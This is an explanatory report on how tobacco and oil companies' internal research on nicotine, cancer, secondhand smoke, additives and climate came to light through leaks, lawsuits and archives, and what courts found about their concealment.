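# Internal research that tobacco and oil companies withheld, and what it predicts about AI developers

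## How the documents came to light

For much of the twentieth century, cigarette manufacturers studied nicotine and disease in their own laboratories, and from the 1970s some oil companies projected how much burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. Critics accuse both industries of contradicting in public what their scientists told them. Leaks, lawsuits, archives and newspaper reporting later made much of the research public, and people who wonder what AI developers know about the dangers of their own systems now often cite these two cases.

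In April and May 1958, three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, toured the United States and Canada and met people from the American cigarette companies, including Philip Morris. They later reported that everyone they had met, with one exception, "believed that smoking causes lung cancer". In March 1998, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, was testifying in a Minnesota courtroom when a lawyer asked him how many people had died as a result of smoking. He answered, "I don't know if anybody has died". *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999), an essay by one of the lawyers who sued the companies, includes both the report and the testimony.

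The comparison needs some care because the visitors used "cause" to mean any chain of events in which smoking was an indispensable link. Their report was also in British American Tobacco's files, so it is evidence of what Philip Morris's people thought in 1958, but not of what Bible had read. Still, Bible was repeating on the stand what the industry had maintained since the 1950s, and the industry had kept the 1958 report secret for almost all of that time.

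In this report, internal research means studies that a company carried out or paid for and controlled, whether or not it published them. A finding is withheld if people inside the company knew it and kept it from the public, regulators or courts. A company's public position is what it or its trade body told the public, customers, investors, lawmakers or courts. A company that publishes a finding in a scientific journal and then buys advertisements denying it has not withheld that finding. This separate case matters a good deal for oil.

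### What the public already knew

Whether a company was hiding something depends on what people outside it knew at the time. A company's lead time is the number of years between a finding inside the company and the first public finding of the same thing. Measuring it requires the dates of a few public findings.

- Smoking and lung cancer: between 1950 and 1953 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies that tied the disease to cigarettes. Wynder and Graham also produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar. In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.
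- Nicotine: the same 1964 committee classed smoking as a habit and declined to call it an addiction. Only in 1988 did a Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, report that cigarettes were addictive and that nicotine was the drug responsible.
- Warming: in 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that greenhouse warming was already under way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, was confident in 1990 that emissions would add to warming but could not yet tell the human effect from natural variation. In 1995 it found "a discernible human influence on global climate".

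Public studies linked smoking to lung cancer early, so companies could mainly withhold the fact that their own scientists believed those studies. The official position on nicotine did not catch up until 1988, so companies' internal research could have been decades ahead of it.

### Discovery, and what can keep documents out of it

Most of what outsiders know about cigarette companies' research came out of lawsuits. In an American civil case, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath before trial. This stage is called discovery, and a session of questioning under oath is called a deposition. Discovery covers confidential papers too, as Multinational Monitor's *I. Meet the Tobacco Papers* explained after the Minnesota case. A state attorney general can also demand documents before suing, by subpoena or by a similar order called a civil investigative demand.

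Documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit can stay out of public view, because companies commonly ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Massachusetts and ExxonMobil proposed one in April 2022, for a lawsuit over the company's statements about climate change. Their *Joint Motion for Entry of Confidentiality Stipulation and Protective Order* would let whoever produces a document stamp it "Confidential" if they believe in good faith that it contains trade secrets or other confidential research or commercial information. A stricter label, "Highly Confidential", would cover sensitive models, forecasts and analysis whose release would very likely seriously harm the company's competitive position. Only people on an approved list could see confidential documents, and they could use them only for that lawsuit.

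A company's confidentiality stamp does not bind the judge, and the other side can challenge it. But under a protective order, a state's lawyers could hold decades of a company's projections and be unable to show any of them to a reporter.

These orders also helped the tobacco companies defend later lawsuits. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), an account by Minnesota's trial lawyers, quotes a complaint that confidentiality orders stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they had found, so each new plaintiff had to start again. It also quotes a 1988 memorandum in which a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, explained that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money.

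Attorney-client privilege allows people to withhold confidential communications that seek or give legal advice. A companion rule protects "work product", the papers that lawyers prepare for litigation. Both rules have good reasons behind them, since without them clients would not be candid and lawyers would stop writing things down. But neither rule covers science as such, and sending a chemist's findings on tar to a law firm does not make them legal advice.

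Under the crime-fraud exception, a client who used legal advice to further a crime or fraud loses legal privilege for the documents concerned. A judge can apply the exception before a verdict. In Minnesota, the trial court made a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence was enough on its face, and then began sorting the documents by category.

### Tobacco: from one box to 92 million pages

Smokers began suing in 1954 and had no success for forty years. By Walburn's account, the companies handed over virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. When *Lartigue v. R. J. Reynolds* went to trial in 1960, the jury found for the company, and the judge was satisfied that the jurors had stopped at the question of whether smoking caused the plaintiff's cancer. Reynolds's files held a 1953 survey in which its scientist Claude Teague concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm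 the link. Ciresi and colleagues say the survey would surely have changed the verdict, but they are not neutral. The plaintiff could also have used the published literature Teague reviewed, though it would have sounded different coming from the defendant's own chemist.

Lawsuits by smokers in the 1980s, above all *Cipollone v. Liggett*, forced tobacco companies to hand over about 1.7 million pages. In April 1994 seven tobacco executives told a congressional subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The breakthrough was a leak the next month. On 12 May Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of about 4,000 pages from inside Brown and Williamson, British American Tobacco's American affiliate. The sender was given as "Mr. Butts". Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied the papers while working for a law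 firm that represented the company.

Glantz gave the box to the university library. Brown and Williamson sued to get the papers back and lost, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to the UCSF Library. The company also released about 4,000 pages of its own choosing to counter the leak, but Glantz (2021) recalls in *Tobacco documents* that these pages filled gaps in the leaked papers and made the story more damning.

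On 19 July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published five papers on the collection, which filled nearly half the issue. The lead paper, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), also drew on documents from Congress and from the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. Glantz and his co-authors concluded that the two companies had recognised nicotine as addictive more than thirty years earlier, which would put them over two decades ahead of Koop. The word "keyhole" was fair because the core of the evidence was a few thousand pages about one corporate family, which one person had taken from one law firm.

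Jeffrey Wigand, a former top research executive at Brown and Williamson, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company's executives regarded cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine". Solberg (1997), in *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation*, a history written while the suits were still running, records that CBS withheld the interview in November 1995 for fear of a lawsuit and broadcast parts of it in January 1996. Several former Philip Morris employees came forward in the same period. An insider can explain what a document meant, but the documents mattered more because a jury has to decide whether to believe an insider.

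Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in August 1994. Minnesota's lawyers guessed that the best documents were still in the companies' files and built the case around getting them, although many lawyers thought the leaked papers were enough. The companies objected to almost every request, and their lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". Just getting the companies' indexes of their own papers took sixteen months, eight trial court orders and a trip to the US Supreme Court. The companies eventually delivered about 35 million pages by the truckload, with thousands of pages on tobacco beetles mixed in, and a team of senior lawyers read them one page at a time.

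The last dispute was over attorney-client privilege. Lawyers had been unusually close to the industry's science. According to a 1978 note from the files of the manufacturer Lorillard, the industry had "abdicated" the direction of its research to them. The courts found that many of the documents withheld as privileged were scientific and had never been privileged, and they ordered others released under the crime-fraud exception. In April 1998, with the trial well under way, the US Supreme Court refused to halt the handover, and about 39,000 documents reached the plaintiffs (McCallum 1998, *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court*, Minnesota Public Radio). One of them, a 1955 compilation of studies on smoking and lung cancer by the Reynolds scientist Allen Rodgman, had been in lawyers' files for forty years.

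Some of the documents were less damaging. In its coverage of the first day they were used in court, the Minnesota Daily described a memo on how Reynolds "invalidated" about fifteen research reports a year for faults such as misreading the data. The newspaper noted that nothing shown that day suggested the companies had removed reports from their files.

The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before it went to the jury. The industry agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. Hubert Humphrey III, the attorney general, had insisted that the documents become public, which no state had demanded before. The companies had to keep them in depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, for ten years. Later that year 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required participating companies to put their litigation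 documents on websites. British American Tobacco was not a party, and researchers had to copy the Guildford papers themselves.

The UCSF Library opened its permanent archive in 2002 with 40 million pages. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had violated the racketeering law by misleading the public, and as a result they had to keep posting litigation documents until 2021. By the time that duty expired, the archive held 15,022,232 documents totaling 92,553,761 pages, by Glantz's count, and 1,033 papers, books, news stories and government reports had used them.

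A large collection can still be incomplete or unrepresentative. Minnesota's lawyers copied one to two percent of what they received, perhaps half a million pages, and picked them for use as trial exhibits. Lawyers in every other state with a case then worked from the same "Minnesota Select" set, which favours incriminating pages. Destroying documents would bias the record the other way, and Thomas Osdene, a senior Philip Morris research official, wrote himself a note about destroying documents sent to his home. Anyone who suspects that a famous tobacco memo is out of context can read the file around it in the archive, which nobody can do for most oil companies.

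### Oil: archives first, courts later

In the autumn of 2015, Inside Climate News, a nonprofit news site, and the *Los Angeles Times*, working with Columbia University's journalism school, published separate investigations of Exxon's climate research in the 1970s and 1980s. Without needing a court order, reporters found papers in a collection that ExxonMobil had given to the University of Texas and in a Calgary archive of records from its Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil. Retired employees gave interviews and supplied more documents. Some of the research had appeared in scientific journals at the time, so the argument about Exxon is less about secrecy than the argument about cigarettes, and largely about whether the company's public statements contradicted its research.

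The public record on the oil companies is much thinner than the one on tobacco. The journalists worked from hundreds of pages, and nobody outside the companies has reviewed and published the rest. The unpublished papers may include more damaging evidence, as well as documents that would put the known ones in a better light.

States then tried to obtain the files through legal demands. New York's attorney general subpoenaed Exxon in November 2015, and Massachusetts issued a civil investigative demand in 2016. Exxon asked a court to set aside the Massachusetts demand, but in January 2017 Judge Heidi Brieger refused to excuse the company from handing over decades of documents, Fortune (2017) reported. The state's highest court agreed the next year, and in January 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's appeal. Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general, told the Associated Press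 that this cleared the way for the investigation.

Massachusetts sued that October, alleging that Exxon had deceived investors and consumers about climate change. Exxon moved the case to federal court, and a judge sent it back. Exxon then invoked a law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them, and lost that argument in the state's high court in May 2022, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. In April 2025 a judge ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to produce documents as well. A year later the two sides were fighting over depositions. The state planned to question witnesses on hundreds of topics, some going back nearly 50 years, and Exxon called this a "massive fishing expedition" (quoted in Manganis 2026, *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'*). Exxon's description may be fair, but the state can't ask what the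 company knew in the late 1970s without going back that far.

Connecticut has a similar case against Exxon, and a judge has allowed it to proceed to discovery. The state wants Exxon to disclose its internal climate research, among other things, according to *Connecticut is closer than ever to putting Exxon on trial*, by the advocacy group Center for Climate Integrity. A House committee has already obtained industry documents. In November 2021 it subpoenaed four oil companies, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, and it published a selection of what it received. Most of the material dated from after 2015, so it is better evidence of the industry's recent messaging than of what its scientists knew in 1980.

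### Suncor v. Boulder

A Colorado lawsuit may determine whether many more of these cases reach discovery. The city and county of Boulder filed it in April 2018 against ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian company with a refinery in the state. Boulder wants the companies to help pay for wildfires, floods, droughts and heat waves. It alleges that they knowingly changed the climate by selling fossil fuels while concealing or misrepresenting the danger. The parties spent five years arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that federal law did not block it.

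The companies appealed, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries caused by greenhouse gases that cross state and national borders. It also told the parties to address whether it had jurisdiction, because it normally reviews only final judgments and Boulder's case has barely begun.

At the Supreme Court argument on 5 October 2026, Kannon Shanmugam, for ExxonMobil, argued that the Constitution's structure leaves room only for federal law. The Trump administration supported the companies. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported this, and Chief Justice John Roberts observed that people often sue in their own state over harm from conduct elsewhere. Justice Brett Kavanaugh was more receptive to Shanmugam's argument and cited a "wall of precedents" against state suits over interstate pollution. Kevin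 Russell, for Boulder, answered that the case was about deception, not emissions. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that much of the questioning still treated it as a pollution case. Boulder's position is harder to defend because a trial judge dismissed its consumer-protection claim in 2024. The remaining claims are nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and conspiracy, and only conspiracy sounds much like deception.

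By early December 2026 the court had not ruled. A decision is expected before the summer of 2027, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in an oil company, withdrew a week before the argument, so eight justices will decide and a tie is possible. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place without binding any other state. A finding that the court lacks jurisdiction would also send Boulder back to the Colorado courts. A win for the companies could end Boulder's suit and others like it before the companies have to search their files for internal documents.

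More than 30 such cases are pending, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies’ Appeal* (2026), and the appeal can slow them whatever its result. Defendants may ask other judges to suspend discovery until the Supreme Court rules, which could delay the plaintiffs by a year or more. Suits that rest on what a company told its customers and investors are the least vulnerable to the appeal. When a federal judge sent the Massachusetts case back to state court in 2020, he found the state's allegations "far afield" of any uniquely federal interest. That case is already in discovery, on topics spanning 50 years.

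## The case that cigarette companies knew and hid it

The US government has already won a trial over what cigarette companies knew, while Massachusetts still has to prove at trial what Exxon knew about the climate. The government sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had known many of the facts about disease and addiction for at least fifty years. She wrote that they had denied those facts "consistently, repeatedly, and with enormous skill and sophistication". Her introduction is reprinted on a campaign group's web page, Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006).

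Scholars have drawn much the same conclusion from the documents. Glantz and his co-authors argued it from the Brown and Williamson papers in 1995. In *The Cigarette Century* (2007), the historian Allan Brandt traces the deception to December 1953, when company presidents decided to pay for research and publicity that would make a scientific question look unsettled. In *Golden Holocaust* (2011), the historian of science Robert Proctor goes furthest, treating public ignorance about cigarettes as something the industry manufactured. Both historians have taken a side, since Brandt testified for the government before Kessler and Proctor has testified for smokers, and the companies hired historians too.

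### What Kessler found

The government sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. The government had to show a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so the companies would have won if they had merely been wrong about their product.

Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, took written testimony from 162 more and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. She found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, low-tar cigarettes, marketing to the young and secondhand smoke. In finding 4034, which Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces, she wrote that at different times they had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. She found that they did this to maintain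 their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), which upheld most of her ruling on appeal, quotes her finding that "within their corporate walls, Defendants openly recognized the addictiveness of cigarettes".

Executives seldom write down that they are lying, so Kessler mostly had to infer what they knew. The appeal judges described a typical case in which company scientists keep finding something, such as that smoking is addictive, internal memoranda acknowledge it, and a chief executive or another senior officer then tells the public the opposite. A court may conclude from this that the officer meant to deceive, even if nobody can show that a particular memorandum reached the officer's desk.

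In a few cases Kessler had more direct evidence. Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television in 1971 that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies. Two years earlier his vice president for research, Helmut Wakeham, had given him contrary information. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, warned its president that a court might find them to be "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

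The companies argued on appeal that Kessler had combined what different employees knew and attributed it all to the corporation. The appeal judges doubted that "collective intent", a phrase she had used, was sound law, but they upheld her ruling because she had also found that individual senior officials knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true.

Her ruling came in a civil case, where the government needs to show only that its account is more likely than not. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. The appeal judges dismissed the two trade bodies from the case. They reviewed her findings of fact under a rule that defers heavily to the trial judge, and admitted that they might not have reached all of her conclusions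 themselves.

The companies also attacked the government's witnesses as lifelong members of "the public health community". Mooney's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler's answer that, by the same logic, she would have to disbelieve the defence witnesses, most of whom had earned a great deal from the companies and other large corporations.

### Cancer: the open question

In 1953, after the studies by Wynder, Graham, Doll and Hill had frightened smokers, the presidents of five manufacturers met and hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would advertise its filters or its tobacco as "less likely to cause you-know-what". On 4 January 1954 the industry ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in newspapers across the country. In it, the manufacturers said that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused lung cancer, that they believed their products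 were not injurious to health, and that they would pay for more research. Kessler found that the industry kept to this position for more than forty years.

R. J. Reynolds's own chemists were coming to the opposite view. Claude Teague had surveyed the cancer studies less than a year before the advertisement ran. In 1956 Reynolds scientists described the presence of carcinogenic compounds in cigarette smoke as "now well established". In 1962 Alan Rodgman, who had compiled the studies later kept in lawyers' files, told management that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". Reynolds nevertheless told newspaper readers in 1984 that the connection between smoking and disease was "an open controversy".

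How damning this is depends on the date. Even Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, dates the scientific consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964, and her section headings describe the evidence between 1953 and 1964 as growing "Although No Consensus Had Yet Been Reached". So the *Frank Statement* was not plainly false about the state of the science when it appeared in 1954. The stronger charge is that the companies said "not proven" while their own scientists were persuaded, and kept saying it for decades after almost everyone else was persuaded.

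Philip Morris hired William Farone in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, and he stayed for eighteen years. "There was widespread acceptance that smoking caused disease," he told the court. He testified that he had never met a scientist at the company who denied it, and that the executives he spoke with discussed how to respond to the evidence but never questioned whether it was valid. Farone saw his own job as an admission, because a company that believed its cigarettes were harmless would have had no reason to hire him. In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer sent Cullman a "warning" that research sponsored jointly by several manufacturers had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema.

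### Nicotine at British American Tobacco and Brown and Williamson

The papers that Merrell Williams copied are the main evidence of what cigarette companies knew about nicotine in the early 1960s. In 1962 Sir Charles Ellis, British American Tobacco's scientific adviser, told a company research conference in Southampton that smoking was a habit of addiction. The company then paid the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contract laboratory in Geneva, to study nicotine's effects on the body. In two projects called Hippo I and Hippo II, Battelle's scientists gave nicotine to animals, studied its effects on the glands that govern the response to stress, and compared it with reserpine, a tranquilliser. Based on this work, two of the scientists suggested in 1963 that addiction develops because a regular smoker's hormonal system adapts to nicotine and falls out of balance without it, so the smoker craves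 another dose without knowing why.

Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's general counsel, read the Battelle reports and wrote a memorandum about them on 17 July 1963. He wrote that nicotine was addictive: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In the same sentence, he credited the drug with relieving stress. The memorandum as a whole is hopeful. Yeaman thought that if nicotine did people some good, and a new filter could remove what harmed them, the company would have a product it could defend.

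While the Surgeon General's advisory committee was preparing its 1964 report, which classified smoking as a habit, British American Tobacco and Brown and Williamson discussed giving the committee the Battelle research and decided against it.

This is about the clearest case of withholding in the tobacco record. The two companies had paid for relevant research and their lawyer had drawn a conclusion from it, but they chose not to answer when an official committee was asking the same question. The reports might not have changed the committee's mind, since Battelle presented its theory of addiction as tentative, even in the title, but the committee never had the chance to judge the theory for itself.

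A Brown and Williamson employee wrote in 1978 that very few consumers knew nicotine was addictive. In 1980, British American Tobacco researchers considering the rest of the century suggested that the firm should learn to see itself as a drug company. Company conferences covered nicotine and how smokers regulate their dose as late as 1984. In 1994, Brown and Williamson's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, was one of the seven executives who told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

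### Victor DeNoble's rats

Philip Morris did its own experiments. Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined its research centre in Richmond, Virginia, in April 1980 to set up an animal laboratory. The company's chemists made several hundred analogues of nicotine, molecules slightly different from the original, in search of one that would keep nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart and blood vessels. DeNoble read the programme's reports back to about 1970. He testified that all of the company's nicotine research assumed that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain, and that he never heard anyone there seriously dispute this. This account comes from *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his sworn statement for the government in the trial before Kessler.

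To test whether an analogue was rewarding, he first needed a test that worked for nicotine. He used a method called self-administration, which an outside researcher had invented in 1962:

1. A surgeon fits a rat with a line into a vein, and an experimenter connects the line to a pump.
2. The rat goes into a chamber with two levers. One does nothing. The other makes the pump deliver a dose of the drug.
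3. Circuitry records every press. If the rat presses the drug lever more and more often and keeps it up over time, the drug counts as a reinforcer. The dead lever shows whether the rat is simply restless.

At least three groups outside the company had already published similar nicotine studies, but they had used food to get the animals to press the lever, so it was hard to tell whether the rats wanted the nicotine or the food. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele used no food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. The rats pressed the lever for nicotine alone and continued until the supply stopped. When the experimenters cut the dose per press, the rats pressed more often, as one would expect if they wanted a certain amount.

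DeNoble and Mele then tested where in the body nicotine acted to produce this behaviour. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not take nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects in the rest of the body but not in the brain, kept pressing the lever for it. Nicotine's action on the brain therefore drove the behaviour. The study used 18 rats, which DeNoble considered a large number for an experiment in which each animal serves as its own control.

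DeNoble called nicotine a "weak reinforcer", meaning that rats will not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. He pointed out that alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so the label does not establish how a drug affects people. He did not think self-administration alone proves addiction, but it is one of the hallmarks of a drug that people may abuse. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a government research agency, used the same basic procedure to screen for that risk.

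The laboratory's rats also became tolerant to nicotine over days of injections, needing more of it for the same effect. Rats that had been receiving nicotine regularly showed no change in behaviour when the experimenters stopped giving it, which suggested that they were not physically dependent. Acetaldehyde, another constituent of smoke, was also a reinforcer, and doses of nicotine and acetaldehyde that did nothing separately kept rats pressing when combined. Executives in New York asked for the most reinforcing ratio, and the preliminary answer was one to one. A colleague, Frank Ryan, then found that cigarettes' nicotine and acetaldehyde yields together could predict which sold best. DeNoble remembered an accuracy above 80 per cent, while notes of the meeting record 96. This after-the-fact correlation is weak evidence about smokers, but the company took the subject seriously enough to give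 acetaldehyde a code name, E-44.

According to DeNoble, the only study Philip Morris encouraged him to publish was the one on withdrawal, which reported that nicotine did not produce dependence in rats. His manager, James Charles, recommended him for promotion in March 1983 and singled out that finding as "Most important for PM and the industry". The company refused him permission to publish the tolerance study and the work locating one of nicotine's sites of action in the brain. He did not try to publish the acetaldehyde results because the company regarded them as highly confidential.

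The company at first made an exception for the self-administration paper. DeNoble submitted the manuscript for internal review in the autumn of 1982, and in January 1983 the company let him send it to *Psychopharmacology*. The journal accepted it and scheduled it for September. In July Thomas Osdene, the director of research, and Charles told DeNoble to withdraw the paper and cancelled his presentation to the American Psychological Association. DeNoble did not remember the exact reason for the withdrawal, but thought Charles had called the work sensitive and said that New York was worried about the timing. Company lawyers had spent about six months copying the laboratory's files. Charles and Osdene told DeNoble this was because the industry was under threat of litigation. Rose Cipollone filed her suit that August.

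Senior executives knew about the rat experiments. At a presentation in New York in late 1982, Ross Millhiser, then a senior executive of Philip Morris USA, asked DeNoble why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In November 1983 Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble believed to be the company's president, came to watch the rats with a company lawyer, Fred Newman. Pollack asked whether this meant that nicotine was addicting, and Newman told DeNoble not to answer. Newman then asked whether a government agency would use the same procedure. When DeNoble said yes, Newman replied, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!"

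On 5 April 1984 Charles praised DeNoble's work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals that day. DeNoble was told this was because the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he went back the next week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone.

DeNoble asked for permission to publish in 1985, and Osdene refused in writing. Early in 1986 DeNoble and Mele sent the self-administration and brain-site papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway. They also presented the tolerance work at a conference in St Louis. On 23 April a Philip Morris lawyer, Eric Taussig, wrote to remind DeNoble of the open-ended confidentiality agreement he had signed. In September, after DeNoble had spoken at another conference, Taussig threatened action over any further breach. DeNoble telephoned the journal. It was too late to stop publication of the brain-site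 paper, but he withdrew the self-administration paper for the second time in three years. No journal had published it by the time he testified.

DeNoble now lectures schoolchildren about addiction, and he was recalling conversations from twenty years earlier. The most colourful exchanges rest on his word, but the outline of his account is supported by trial exhibits, which included the 1983 annual report, the promotion memorandum, Osdene's refusal and both of Taussig's letters.

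The story became public in the spring of 1994. William Campbell, Philip Morris's chief executive, told Congress on 14 April that smoking was not addictive and that the company had not hidden research showing nicotine to be addictive. DeNoble testified before the same subcommittee two weeks later. DeNoble's own caution gives Campbell's denial some support, because the unpublished paper did not conclude that nicotine was addictive, and other scientists were pursuing the same question. But the denial doesn't explain why the company twice stopped a paper that claimed so little. In 1982, while DeNoble was preparing the manuscript and Philip Morris was paying for experiments that tested nicotine the way researchers test cocaine, the Tobacco Institute issued a press release that, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, compared people's attachment to cigarettes to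 their attachment to "tennis, jogging, candy, rock music" and hamburgers.

### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarette companies may have been further ahead of outside scientists in understanding how people smoke than in understanding addiction. A machine that smokes in a fixed way records less tar and nicotine from a low-tar cigarette than from a regular one. In what researchers call compensation, smokers take more puffs, inhale more deeply or cover the filter's ventilation holes until they get their usual dose of nicotine, and with it the usual tar.

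A 1978 British American Tobacco memorandum described how most habitual smokers compensated for weaker cigarettes, so that those who switched to a weaker brand would take in more tar to get the same amount of nicotine. The appeal judges accepted that for some time the companies understood this better than public health officials and regulators did. Farone testified that his colleagues and supervisors at Philip Morris tried to keep the company from acknowledging it publicly. The industry sold low-tar brands as "health reassurance" to smokers who were thinking of quitting. Because this gave people who might have quit a reason to switch instead, compensation was perhaps the most harmful fact the industry withheld. In 2006 Kessler banned "light" and "low tar" from cigarette packs and ordered the companies to publish corrections.

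### Secondhand smoke and the Cologne laboratory

Mainstream smoke is the smoke a smoker draws through the cigarette. Sidestream smoke rises from the burning tip between puffs and makes up most of what other people in the room breathe. Philip Morris tested both in animals at INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne. It had bought the laboratory because, as an executive put it, Europe offered a place for "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Few people at Philip Morris knew what INBIFO did.

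In the *Lancet* in 2004, Pascal Diethelm, Jean-Charles Rielle and Martin McKee used company papers to reconstruct the tests. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004) summarises their findings. INBIFO's scientists exposed some rats to mainstream smoke and others to sidestream smoke, at equal concentrations of particles. Both groups were exhausted after each day's exposure. The mainstream rats recovered overnight, but the sidestream rats still had shaggy fur the next morning and made whistling, rattling sounds as they breathed. They also fared worse on weight, food intake, temperature and breathing rate. The scientists estimated that they would have had to triple the concentration of mainstream smoke to produce similar reactions.

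The lesions were in the nose, where sidestream smoke caused more wasting and death in the tissue that detects smells. Flat, hardened cells often replaced the normal lining and its fine hairs. Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor and longtime Philip Morris consultant, reported to Osdene that "The extent of cornification observed in these animals has never been seen before". Cornification is the hardening of tissue into something like the outer skin.

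*Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke* (Schick and Glantz, 2005) covers more of the laboratory's reports. Schick and Glantz calculated that inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic as mainstream smoke per gram of particles. Over 21 days, it damaged the lining of rats' airways at concentrations as low as 2 micrograms of particles per litre of air. They noted that more than twenty years after INBIFO's experiments, outside scientists still had little published data on how fresh sidestream smoke affects living animals, which gave Philip Morris a longer lead on this point than on almost any other in the record.

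In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had more lung cancer than those married to non-smokers. The Tobacco Institute published advertisements and press releases claiming that his statistics contained an error. Kessler found that the institute knew there was no such error. She based this on industry consultants, who later told two of the manufacturers that Hirayama was right and that the institute had known it.

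The experiments undermined any assurance that the smoke in a room was just a weaker version of what smokers inhale. But nasal damage in rats does not establish that secondhand smoke gives people lung cancer, and Philip Morris could reasonably have said so if it had published the results. Diethelm and Rielle were not neutral readers of these papers, because Rylander had sued them for accusing him of secretly working for the industry. He lost in the Geneva courts, and a university ethics committee later concluded that he had kept quiet about toxic effects he knew of. Rylander rejected both findings.

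### Project MIX

The companies' publications can mislead as well. In 1997, expecting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start regulating cigarettes, Philip Morris began testing 333 additives under the name Project MIX. Its scientists divided the additives into three overlapping groups, made cigarettes with a low and a high level of each group, and compared the smoke with that of a control cigarette containing only tobacco. In January 2002 they published four papers in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, concluding that the additives did not make smoke more toxic. The company had already cited the papers to defend menthol, cocoa, liquorice and other ingredients.

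Wertz, Kyriss, Glantz and colleagues compared the publications with the company's internal papers in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* (2011). They believed that the laboratory work was sound and the raw data probably unbiased, but they objected to the arithmetic.

Cigarettes with additives produced 13 to 28 per cent more total particulate matter, the solid and liquid particles in smoke. The published charts showed the amount of each toxin per milligram of particles. If additives raise a toxin by 20 per cent and the particles by 28 per cent, the amount of toxin per milligram falls to 1.20 ÷ 1.28, or about 94 per cent of the control. The chart would show a 6 per cent drop, although the smoker inhales more of the toxin.

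Wertz and colleagues recalculated the results per cigarette and per milligram of nicotine. The table shows the number of smoke constituents that changed by a fifth or more, counting a constituent once for each additive group in which it changed.

| Basis of comparison | Rose by 20% or more | Fell by more than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Per milligram of particles | 7 | 24 |
| Per cigarette | 18 | 12 |
| Per milligram of nicotine | 23 | 9 |

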